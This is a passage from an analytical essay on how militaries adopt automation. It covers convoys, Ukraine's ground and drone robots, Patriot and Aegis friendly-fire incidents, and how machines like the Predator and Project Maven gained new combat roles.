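Even the fully autonomous convoy leaves 22% of the soldiers at risk, presumably the escorts. Keeping one soldier in every follower truck reduces protection by only nine percentage points compared with the partially unmanned convoy. Most of the partially unmanned convoy's benefit therefore comes from removing the second person from the cab, which doesn't require a truck that can drive with nobody aboard.

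When an empty truck meets an obstacle it can't handle, it stops, and the trucks behind it stop too, which makes the convoy an easy target. A soldier in the cab can take the wheel and drive on, which is why RAND recommended the minimally manned convoy as a first step.

RAND also warned that pressure to protect soldiers with automated trucks might build before the Army had solved the technical problems, and it urged the Army to prepare accurate assessments of the technology's readiness. RAND estimated that convoys could drive on highways with no one in the follower trucks by 2019 at the earliest, according to key findings reproduced by an Argentine defence university in *Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*. But in February 2020 McKay thought this was still several years away.

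### Why the Army started again

In 2021 the Army planned to have six transport companies with leader-follower equipment on every truck from fiscal 2023, but it closed the programme that year instead. According to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*, the Army paid the truck maker Oshkosh and the software company Robotic Research to wind down the work and turn the vehicles back into ordinary trucks. Robotic Research said its deal was worth $53.1 million.

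The Army kept its goal but switched from developing its own system to asking companies to fit existing products to its trucks. It wanted up to six trucks converted in the first year and 50 or more within 30 months. Kevin O'Brien of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the competition, said there had been a revolution in uncrewed ground vehicles in the private sector, and credited the DARPA races with inspiring the early work. The Army chose three companies in December 2023 and aimed to equip its first unit in fiscal 2026, with one soldier leading four trucks, the same ratio as in 2021.

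A report from Harvard's Belfer Center blames slow adoption on institutional resistance and traditional ways of buying equipment, and recommends commercial software and constant experiments with frontline units. The six years spent on a system that the Army then removed from its trucks support the criticism of how it buys equipment. But the Army's rapid build-up of bomb disposal robots shows it can move quickly when a machine works and the need is urgent. Even private companies, with no military culture to overcome, took much of the two decades after the DARPA races to get self-driving cars onto public roads.

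The newest American tests do not involve dangerous jobs. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a competition with up to $30 million in prizes, which could lead to replacements for some of the Pentagon's 150,000 "non-tactical" vehicles, such as sedans and vans. Five teams reached testing at Fort Benning and Fort Hood. The vehicles arrived at Fort Benning on 4 November 2026. People first drive them to map the approved routes, which avoid the airfield, ammunition stores and tactical compounds. The companies then test the software with a safety driver on board.

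One of the five teams includes Forterra, formerly Robotic Research. The company that fitted out trucks for roads with bombs on them is now preparing a ride service that soldiers will call with an app. The argument for these vehicles is that they save labour. An Army technology chief told reporters that soldiers should have more time for things other than "driving water and MREs [ration packs] around post". Like the quiet-road truck in the earlier example, these vehicles will run on roads where a failure does little harm. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports plans for rougher conditions, but that work is also experimental and is taking place at a camp in Minnesota.

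### Ukraine's last few miles

The pressure RAND worried about did build in Ukraine. The Defence Ministry's monthly count of ground-robot missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the total for the year passed 100,000 by 20 August, an average of one mission every three and a half minutes.

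Very few of these missions involve fighting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026, and it reports using robots for all its battlefield evacuations of dead and wounded soldiers. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment makes up to 90% of its deliveries by robot.

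According to Bidochko, large trucks take supplies to distribution points in the rear. From there soldiers move the loads to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. Each transfer means smaller loads and more movement for Russian drones to spot. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Robots took over the stretch beyond the last point ordinary vehicles could reach at a tolerable risk.

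Robots are not very reliable near the front line. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed or disabled six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre mission. Bidochko thinks losing six robots to save him was justifiable, because the alternative was to keep sending rescue teams through the same ground. In March 2026, another robot spent 12 hours fetching a casualty near Pokrovsk, travelling about 12 kilometres each way. A drone hit it and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived.

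Losses of ground robots have been getting worse. Andrii Kopach, who commands ground robots in the Khartiia corps, said in August 2026 that a robot around Kupiansk lasted three or four missions, down from eight or nine, and from 12 to 15 before that. He blamed mines and the Russian drone crews assigned to hunt robots, as reported in *Від 15 місій до 3–4* on the Ukrainian site Texty. If robots had lasted only that long along the whole front, Ukraine would have lost between 6,000 and 8,000 of them on its August missions, so Kupiansk is probably among the worst sectors.

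### How much do the robots drive themselves?

People still steer most of these robots remotely, often over Starlink satellite internet. The best-documented exception is a supply run by Kopach's unit in the Kharkiv region, which Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reported on 28 October. Software drove 93% of the 20-kilometre route, and an operator steered the other 1.4 kilometres.

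Before the run, the unit scanned the route with lidar from a separate system that travelled along it, and used the scan to build a 3D model of the terrain. During the run, the robot's cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software determined how to manoeuvre. The operator could change the route and set the speed for each section. Kopach compares the operator's new role to a dispatcher's and hopes that one person will eventually supervise several robots.

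The route must have been easier than most. According to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), the software can so far handle on average only 20–30% of typical routes because of difficult terrain and barriers. On this run, the operator took over at dense vegetation. A map made in advance also goes out of date quickly on a battlefield, where one shell can change the road, while the roads at Fort Benning change little from month to month.

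The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore has announced a more ambitious operation, in which its AI-driven robots covered a 17-hour front-line route with the Achilles brigade. It calls this the world's first operation of its kind. Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that, in an interview published on 11 November, the company had said only "maybe" about whether its first combat mission was a world first. How often a person had to step in matters more than who came first, and Khartiia's numbers are more useful on that point.

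### Why the gap is so wide

Much of the gap between the two countries is a gap between two jobs. Ukraine hasn't automated the long-haul truck either.

| | American fuel convoy in Iraq, 2007 | Ukrainian supply robot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would otherwise go | A driver and a gunman in each truck, with an armed escort | Soldiers on foot or in small vehicles, under drone attack |
| Distance | Up to 250 miles one way | Often 10 to 20 km one way |
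| Speed | 35 mph (56 km/h) | 10–15 km/h |
| Load | About 8 to 24 tonnes of fuel per truck | Up to 1.5 tons for a new heavy model |
| If it breaks down | The trucks behind it stop | The unit loses a robot and its load |

American supply convoys carried much larger loads than Ukraine's ground robots do. The 16 trucks of a full convoy together carried about 300 tonnes of fuel per trip, roughly the weight that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered in a month. The largest Ukrainian machine in the table is the car-sized robot described in *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026), which the National Guard recently received. It would take 16 of them to replace one 8,000-gallon tanker.

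Exposure probably matters most. Around Kupiansk, enemy action or mines destroy a robot every three or four missions. A soldier's risk must be lower, because people are harder to spot and can take cover, and the Russians deliberately hunt robots. But even if a soldier's risk were only a hundredth as high, about 1 in 350 per trip, he would still be some 30 times as likely to die as someone in an American convoy in Afghanistan. At that level of danger, even a slow robot that often fails is worth using.

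Ukrainian units can accept losing a robot because it is small, carries little and has no soldiers following it. An American truck carries far more, and a breakdown endangers the soldiers behind it, so its failure does more harm even though its route is safer on most days.

Whether remote control is good enough depends on distance and speed. At 35 mph a truck covers almost 16 metres every second, so a one-second break in the signal can put it in a ditch. A robot at 12 km/h moves about three metres in that time. The American jammers that interfered with bomb disposal robots would have been a problem for remotely driven trucks too. And with a remote driver for each of 16 trucks, the Army would have saved lives but no labour. Long-haul trucks needed software that could drive, whereas Ukraine could start with robots controlled by an operator over a satellite link and add the software later.

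Terrain favours neither side clearly. The Ukrainian robots cross worse ground, but at a walking or jogging pace, and getting stuck costs less.

Other traffic and rules matter more on American bases and highways than near the front in Ukraine. A truck in the United States could hit a family car, but few civilians drive within reach of Russian attack drones. American testers use approved routes and safety drivers, and the Fort Polk trial included a study of which parts of Army doctrine and training would have to change. Officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps say using ground robots has cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out an order. The machines' limits probably explain more of the delay than rules do, since the leader-follower programme spent years in trials on the Army's own bases without reaching production.

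By the test set out at the start, convoys count against the niche-first pattern only if people kept driving them when a workable machine existed, and for most of the past two decades none existed. Convoys do weaken the idea that danger alone decides the order in which machines take over jobs. The American record better fits the rival explanation, that machines are adopted first where the task is easy. In Ukraine, the danger was high enough for units to accept poor machines for a short, slow version of the job.

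That version may not stay slow. Kopach says that 10–15 km/h is no longer fast enough to survive on supply routes, and he wants manufacturers to build robots with proper suspension. At higher speeds, an operator would have less time to react and a dropped signal would be more serious, problems American trucks have always had. Khartiia plans to use its self-driving system next to evacuate the wounded. Units accept heavy robot losses because nobody is on board, but a robot returning from an evacuation would be carrying a wounded soldier.

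## Where did autonomy arrive before these jobs?

In 1980, the US Navy installed a gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. That was 46 years before Khartiia's supply robot drove most of its route autonomously in October 2026. If autonomy means that the machine makes the decisions, it came early to weapons that had to act faster than people can, or in places no signal could reach. These weapons are the strongest evidence against the idea that militaries adopt autonomy first for dull, dirty and dangerous jobs.

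### Weapons that nobody can steer

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, even if whoever laid it is hundreds of miles away. By 1907 governments were worried enough about these mines to agree at The Hague to ban unanchored ones, unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. In 1943 the German and American navies began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of propellers, because a crew had no practical way to correct a torpedo's course under water.

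A homing torpedo is a better example of autonomy than a mine, which reacts to a single condition and is left out of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The torpedo picks out a target and follows it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, does something similar in the air, circling until it detects a radar and then diving on it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists loitering munitions with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades.

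### A gun that is faster than its crew

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The Navy tested it at sea in 1977, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, and first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, and also checks by itself whether it destroyed them.

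A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. Reading a display and approving each shot would take a sailor most of that time. So the crew make their main decision in advance, when they switch the gun to automatic, and after that they can only stop it.

Phalanx fits only half of the niche-first pattern. The gun entered the Navy through one very narrow job, but not one that sailors had been doing and wanted to be rid of. Although a ship under missile attack is a dangerous place, Phalanx takes nobody off it. The gun protects the crew by reacting faster than they could, whereas a bomb-disposal robot protects the technician by going to the bomb instead.

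### How a Patriot battery fires

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and the Army began using it in 1984. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how it works. He is an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years. The steps from detection to firing are roughly these:

1. The radar detects an object and tracks it.
2. The software classifies the object by its flight path, speed, electronic emissions and whether it answers a coded signal called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The operators see a symbol for, say, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal.
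3. The crew add what they know from elsewhere, such as which friendly aircraft are due back, and check the rules on when they may fire.
4. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it.
5. The interceptor flies to the target, and an operator can still abort it on the way.

The people in charge can therefore choose the mode, hold the launchers on standby, veto a launch and destroy a missile in flight. Hawley complains that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the software's decisions before it fires.

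Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it because the Iraqi ballistic missiles they had to intercept arrived too fast for an operator to approve every step.

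According to Hawley, the Army came home too pleased with the results. He warned about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them for less time. Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, but the official inquiries after 2003 found many of the same problems.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot system mistook the Tornado for a missile because its descent matched the system's criteria, which programmers had made very broad to cover anti-radiation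 missiles from all over the world.

The battery's crew sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that didn't show up in the cockpit. A simpler, unencrypted code could have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

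The crew had about one minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. They fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator. The British inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

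According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's IFF. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the route that planners gave the aircraft. The British explanation is more convincing, because IFF equipment often fails and a battery has to be able to cope when it does.

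After the Tornado shooting, units began keeping their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April this precaution led to a second shooting. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion, intending only to prepare, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

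There was no ballistic missile, and in Hawley's account the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found a Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Hawley's earlier *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes the jet itself as misclassified, as do official summaries. According to a December 2004 newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, military investigators traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries.

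An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18.

Requiring a person to approve each launch would probably have prevented only the launch at the F/A-18, which the system carried out after an order that was meant to do something else. People launched the missile at the Tornado themselves, after accepting the wrong label.

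### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. The Board also found three shortfalls behind the friendly fire:

- The encrypted IFF worked very badly. Training exercises had shown this many times, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
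- Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's displays, software and procedures suited heavy missile attacks. Operation was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software.

A large share of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, partly because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot units shot down two of them, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. But the units engaged only nine real missiles, so those two mistakes made up 18% of their 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements, and might have seemed acceptable in exchange for speed.

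The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would need new software, displays and training. The Air Force had already gone further after the F/A-18 was shot down, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

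Automation had also created a dull job. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The same modes in the Navy

The Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radars to its missiles, has almost the same automatic functions as Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Navy used Aegis with how the Army used Patriot.

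| What the software does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects, and the crew identify them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies objects as friend, unknown or hostile | IFF and identification doctrines | Automatic identification |
| Picks out threats, and the crew fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires unless someone stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

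Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training consisted largely of "rote drills". On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify each aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

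The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, an early Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The Patriot crews had trusted a wrong output, but in this case Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, misread the output and reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

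In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile, and a second missile missed another jet by one or two plane lengths. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working and the sailors on watch didn't know. Navy investigators still held the captain responsible, because other information available to him should have stopped him from firing.

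In these incidents, people kept very different degrees of control over very similar software, depending on the guidance and training they got. There are too few incidents to tell which service had the safer approach, and an Army battery in the desert operates in different conditions from a ship in the Persian Gulf.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed small attack drones toward autonomy by making them hard to control remotely, as seawater did with torpedoes. Many of these drones carry explosives into the target while a pilot steers them over a video link. The link is often worst at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and gets close to Russian jammers.

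The usual solution is to automate only the final approach. The pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target, and software then keeps the target in view and steers towards it. Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that software takes over for the last several hundred metres. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the software steers only briefly. Some interceptor drones can lock on from up to two kilometres, but the pilot has to confirm the target first and can still control the thrust and detonate the drone.

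This technology spread quickly. Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target an operator has chosen. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance reached Ukraine's short-range attack drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

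It is harder to find out what share of drones steer themselves. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* counts about 820,000 Russian targets hit in 2025, but that total doesn't show how many of the drones did so. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final approach.

Evidence on how well the guidance works is also thin. More than 30 military formations use one Ukrainian module, which costs about $50 and reportedly raises the success rate by up to four times. That figure is the best case, probably under heavy jamming, where pilots without the module miss most often. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks, though this may be out of date, since interceptors now chase other drones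 in flight.

But even a much smaller improvement would pay for a $50 module. If a $500 drone hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,500. Adding the module and raising the rate to one in four brings this down to $2,200. (The price of the drone and both hit rates are made up for the example.)

Some Ukrainian drones avoid jamming with a fibre-optic cable instead of software, as some bomb disposal robots do. The cable lets a person steer the drone all the way to the target. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

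So far the software mostly takes over steering, while a person still chooses the target. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

### A revised rule

The niche-first pattern combines two separate choices. Armed forces take people out of the vehicle where the work is tedious or dangerous, but they let the machine decide where it must act quickly or without communications.

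The net-gain formula gives a reason for the second half. A machine that makes mistakes is still worth using if the alternative is a person who can't act in time or whose commands don't arrive. Once the person has time and a working link, the same mistakes are much harder to justify. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute but used procedures designed for threats that allow far less time.

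The rule also fits the earlier cases quite well. People kept steering bomb disposal robots and the Predator, which usually had working links to their operators. Minehunting became most autonomous underwater, where radio barely travels.

Saving labour can also be a reason to hand decisions to software. A person could drive the Army's cars at Fort Benning or steer each of Khartiia's supply robots over satellite internet, so the case for software there depends on whether it makes few enough mistakes to be worth the hours it saves.

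## Do machines stay in the jobs they were bought for?

Armed forces often give a machine new jobs once they have it, sometimes with more at stake than the first. The niche-first pattern depends on this widening. The Predator, bomb disposal robots, Ukraine's ground robots and the Pentagon's Project Maven all began with tedious or dangerous work and were later used to kill, or to help choose whom to kill.

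### The Predator gets a missile

During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept most crewed aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of range of Serbian missiles. Predator drones could fly lower, beneath the clouds, and find Serbian vehicles. But the pilots who had to bomb those vehicles couldn't see the Predator's video, so controllers in Italy tried to describe the right building or tank to them over the radio.

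In April 1999 the Air Force gave its Big Safari office three weeks to add a laser designator to the Predator drone, so that it could mark targets with a spot of laser light for other aircraft to find. The office met the deadline by using turrets the Navy had bought for its helicopters (Whittle 2011, *Predator's Big Safari*). On 2 June a Predator crew marked a building where a Serbian military vehicle was hidden, and an attack jet bombed the building. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day.

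After the war, Air Combat Command, which ran the Predators, removed the lasers because they weren't an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had led the US air forces in Europe during the war, was furious when he took over Air Combat Command in early 2000 and found out. On 1 May his headquarters announced that the Predator was no longer just a reconnaissance aircraft and that arming it was the "next logical step". In July he promised $3 million to fit it with the Hellfire, a 100-pound missile that Army helicopters used against tanks.

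According to Whittle, Big Safari fired the first live missile from a Predator in February 2001, eight months after Jumper told it to plan for the Hellfire. This contradicts Bunker's *Armed Robotic Systems Emergence*, which says the CIA first put missiles on a Predator in 2001. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* also says that Jumper's plan originally had nothing to do with the CIA's hunt for Osama bin Laden. But Whittle thinks the hunt probably explains the hurry to arm the Predator. In September 2000, crews flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan twice thought they had found bin Laden, and both times the United States couldn't organise a strike in time.

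Three reviews slowed the project. Air Force lawyers stopped the hands-on work for ten days because congressional leaders hadn't yet approved the new spending. A Pentagon committee then had to decide whether an armed drone was a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. Big Safari waited nine and a half weeks before the committee decided it was not. In early September 2001, officials were still arguing over whether the CIA could legally use such a weapon.

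Engineers separately tested whether launching the missile would break the drone. Whittle describes no review of whether a crew watching video from another continent could reliably tell whom they were about to kill. He wrote for an institute that the Air Force Association founded and tells the story as a technical success, so he may have left out such doubts.

The armed Predators were in Uzbekistan three days after the attacks of 11 September. On 7 October a crew in the CIA's car park fired a missile from one in combat for the first time, destroying a vehicle and killing men who were probably the Taliban leader's bodyguards. In a briefing that same month, reproduced by FAS, Pentagon officials still said that drones suited "dull, dirty and dangerous" missions, but they also described the Predator with its Hellfire as combat capable.

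### Bomb disposal robots get guns and explosives

By October 2006, the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office had listed "weaponization" among the new uses of American ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. The best-known result was SWORDS, a TALON bomb disposal robot with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired remotely. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, after safety testing. Soldiers never fired them in combat, and the Army didn't buy a fleet.

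In the other case, in July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building for hours while negotiators talked to him. The police chief, David Brown, approved a plan to attach about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb disposal robot. Officers drove the robot to the other side of a wall from the gunman and set off the charge, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

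Officers came up with the plan during the standoff and had no time to formally review the robot as a weapon. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone over the killing. The police didn't have to buy or build anything. Bomb disposal teams already used robots to place explosive charges, as the British Army had done with its Wheelbarrows in the 1970s, so the operator's task was much the same except that the target was a person.

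### Ukraine's ground robots go on the attack

Ukrainian units attacked with ground robots before robot supply runs became routine. According to Bidochko, the Khartiia corps ran the country's first fully robotic ground operation in late 2024. In January 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered only a tenth of what they would a year later. So combat use didn't simply grow out of a mature delivery service, although the two have shared machines and operators.

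In May 2026, one brigade used three robots in a small assault. One distracted the Russians while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal (2026). A robot that can carry 300 kilograms of water to a trench would need little change to deliver explosives instead.

LB.ua's *Військові 123-ї бригади ТрО переправили НРК з кулеметом на берег Кінбурнської коси* (2026) reported that in July, Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade sent a robot on an uncrewed boat to Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip on the Black Sea coast. Ukrainian commandos had raided the spit themselves in 2024. The robot went ashore and fought with a remotely operated machine gun that had AI-assisted targeting. The brigade thinks this was probably the first mission of its kind in the world.

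In September, during an offensive near Lyman called Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps used robots that each carried two grenade launchers. Operators fired the launchers and then blew up the robots inside Russian shelters, according to *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026). *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes heavy drones dropping robots from the air behind Russian lines. According to 24 Kanal, the drones can drop the robots more than 10 kilometres behind the front, and the robots then move towards their targets autonomously.

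The largest known attack by ground robots became public on 6 November. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays Russian accounts of 28 robots. Two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had anti-tank weapons and eight were meant to explode on reaching Russian positions. No Ukrainian infantry took part. Russian channels said their side stopped the attack, and Axe (2026) agrees in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones won this time. The count of 28 comes from the Russian side, which might gain from exaggerating an attack it defeated.

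The danger of any movement near the front prompted all this. A commander in the corps told 24 Kanal that robots had replaced about 6,000 infantry in the most dangerous places during Vivaldi, a figure that presumably includes supply and evacuation work. Brigades and the corps seem to have made the decisions themselves. Published accounts mention no new legal or safety review, though armies don't always announce such reviews.

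### Project Maven moves from video to targets

Drones gave the Pentagon more video than its analysts could watch. In 2017 it set up Project Maven to have software pick out objects in that video, a dull job. But the analysts were often looking for someone to strike, so the software was close to targeting from the beginning.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, but found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This doesn't prove that the software caused the rise, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can also change.

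Maven seems to have become a targeting system without any single order to make it one. By 2022 the Pentagon was dividing up the project, according to *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). One part grew into the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds. This decision-support system combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, and people formally decide what to hit.

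The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, created the urgent need. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Another official there said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000.

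Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that a planner used it to look at a map. The figures show how widely officers used Maven, but not how many targets it proposed.

In March, when commanders were already relying on Maven in the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a formal programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a lasting place in the budget. Hudson, a critic, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike does grave harm to civilians. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) covers one strike that raised the issue, though the strike alone doesn't establish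 what part the software played.

Maven has also spread into lower-stakes work and now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Cameron Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and by late November the Coast Guard wanted it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

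### Why the second job comes more easily

| System and new job | When | Trigger | Who decided | New review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator: firing missiles | Ordered in 2000, first used in combat in October 2001 | Kosovo, then the hunt for bin Laden | General Jumper, then the White House | Yes, on the treaty, the spending and the CIA's legal authority |
| Bomb disposal robot: carrying a machine gun (SWORDS) | 2007 | The war in Iraq | The US Army | Yes, safety testing |
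| Bomb disposal robot: killing a gunman | July 2016 | A standoff in Dallas | The police chief | Not beforehand; a grand jury afterwards |
| Ukraine's ground robots: attacking positions | From late 2024 | Deadly ground near the front | Brigades and corps | None reported |
| Maven: proposing targets | Gradually after 2017, on a huge scale in 2026 | The Iran war | Military commands; Feinberg then made it permanent | No public one before the war |

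The Predator got the most scrutiny, largely because Jumper needed new money and a treaty covered what he wanted to build, which let officials outside his command delay him. The Dallas police needed no money or new equipment, so nobody outside the department had a chance to ask questions. Reviews tend to come with purchases and modifications, and a new use that needs neither can easily avoid them.

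Use widens when something urgent happens and the quickest response is a machine already in service. Its crews know how to run it, and its earlier work has produced data and earned some trust. The force has also paid most of the fixed cost, *K* in the net-gain formula.

Giving a machine a second job can add little to its cost. Big Safari estimated that fitting the Hellfire to the Predator would cost $485,000, less than 0.1% of a programme worth about $600 million. Even the $3 million Jumper eventually offered was only 0.5%. The Army already had more than 11,000 Hellfires in stock. A month after the first strike, Big Safari was asked to let AC-130 gunship crews see Predator video in flight. Within a week it had tested a working system, using screens from a local store.

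An urgent need appears to matter most, because militaries often didn't widen a machine's use without one. In December 1971 the Air Force fired a missile from a Firebee, a target drone, but it never put the armed version into service and lost interest as the Vietnam War ended. In 1996 the Pentagon opposed a congressman's proposal to spend $10 million testing guided weapons with drones. Even the Predator lost its laser once the Kosovo war was over. SWORDS failed even though the war was urgent enough, because the Army wasn't willing to rely on the machine.

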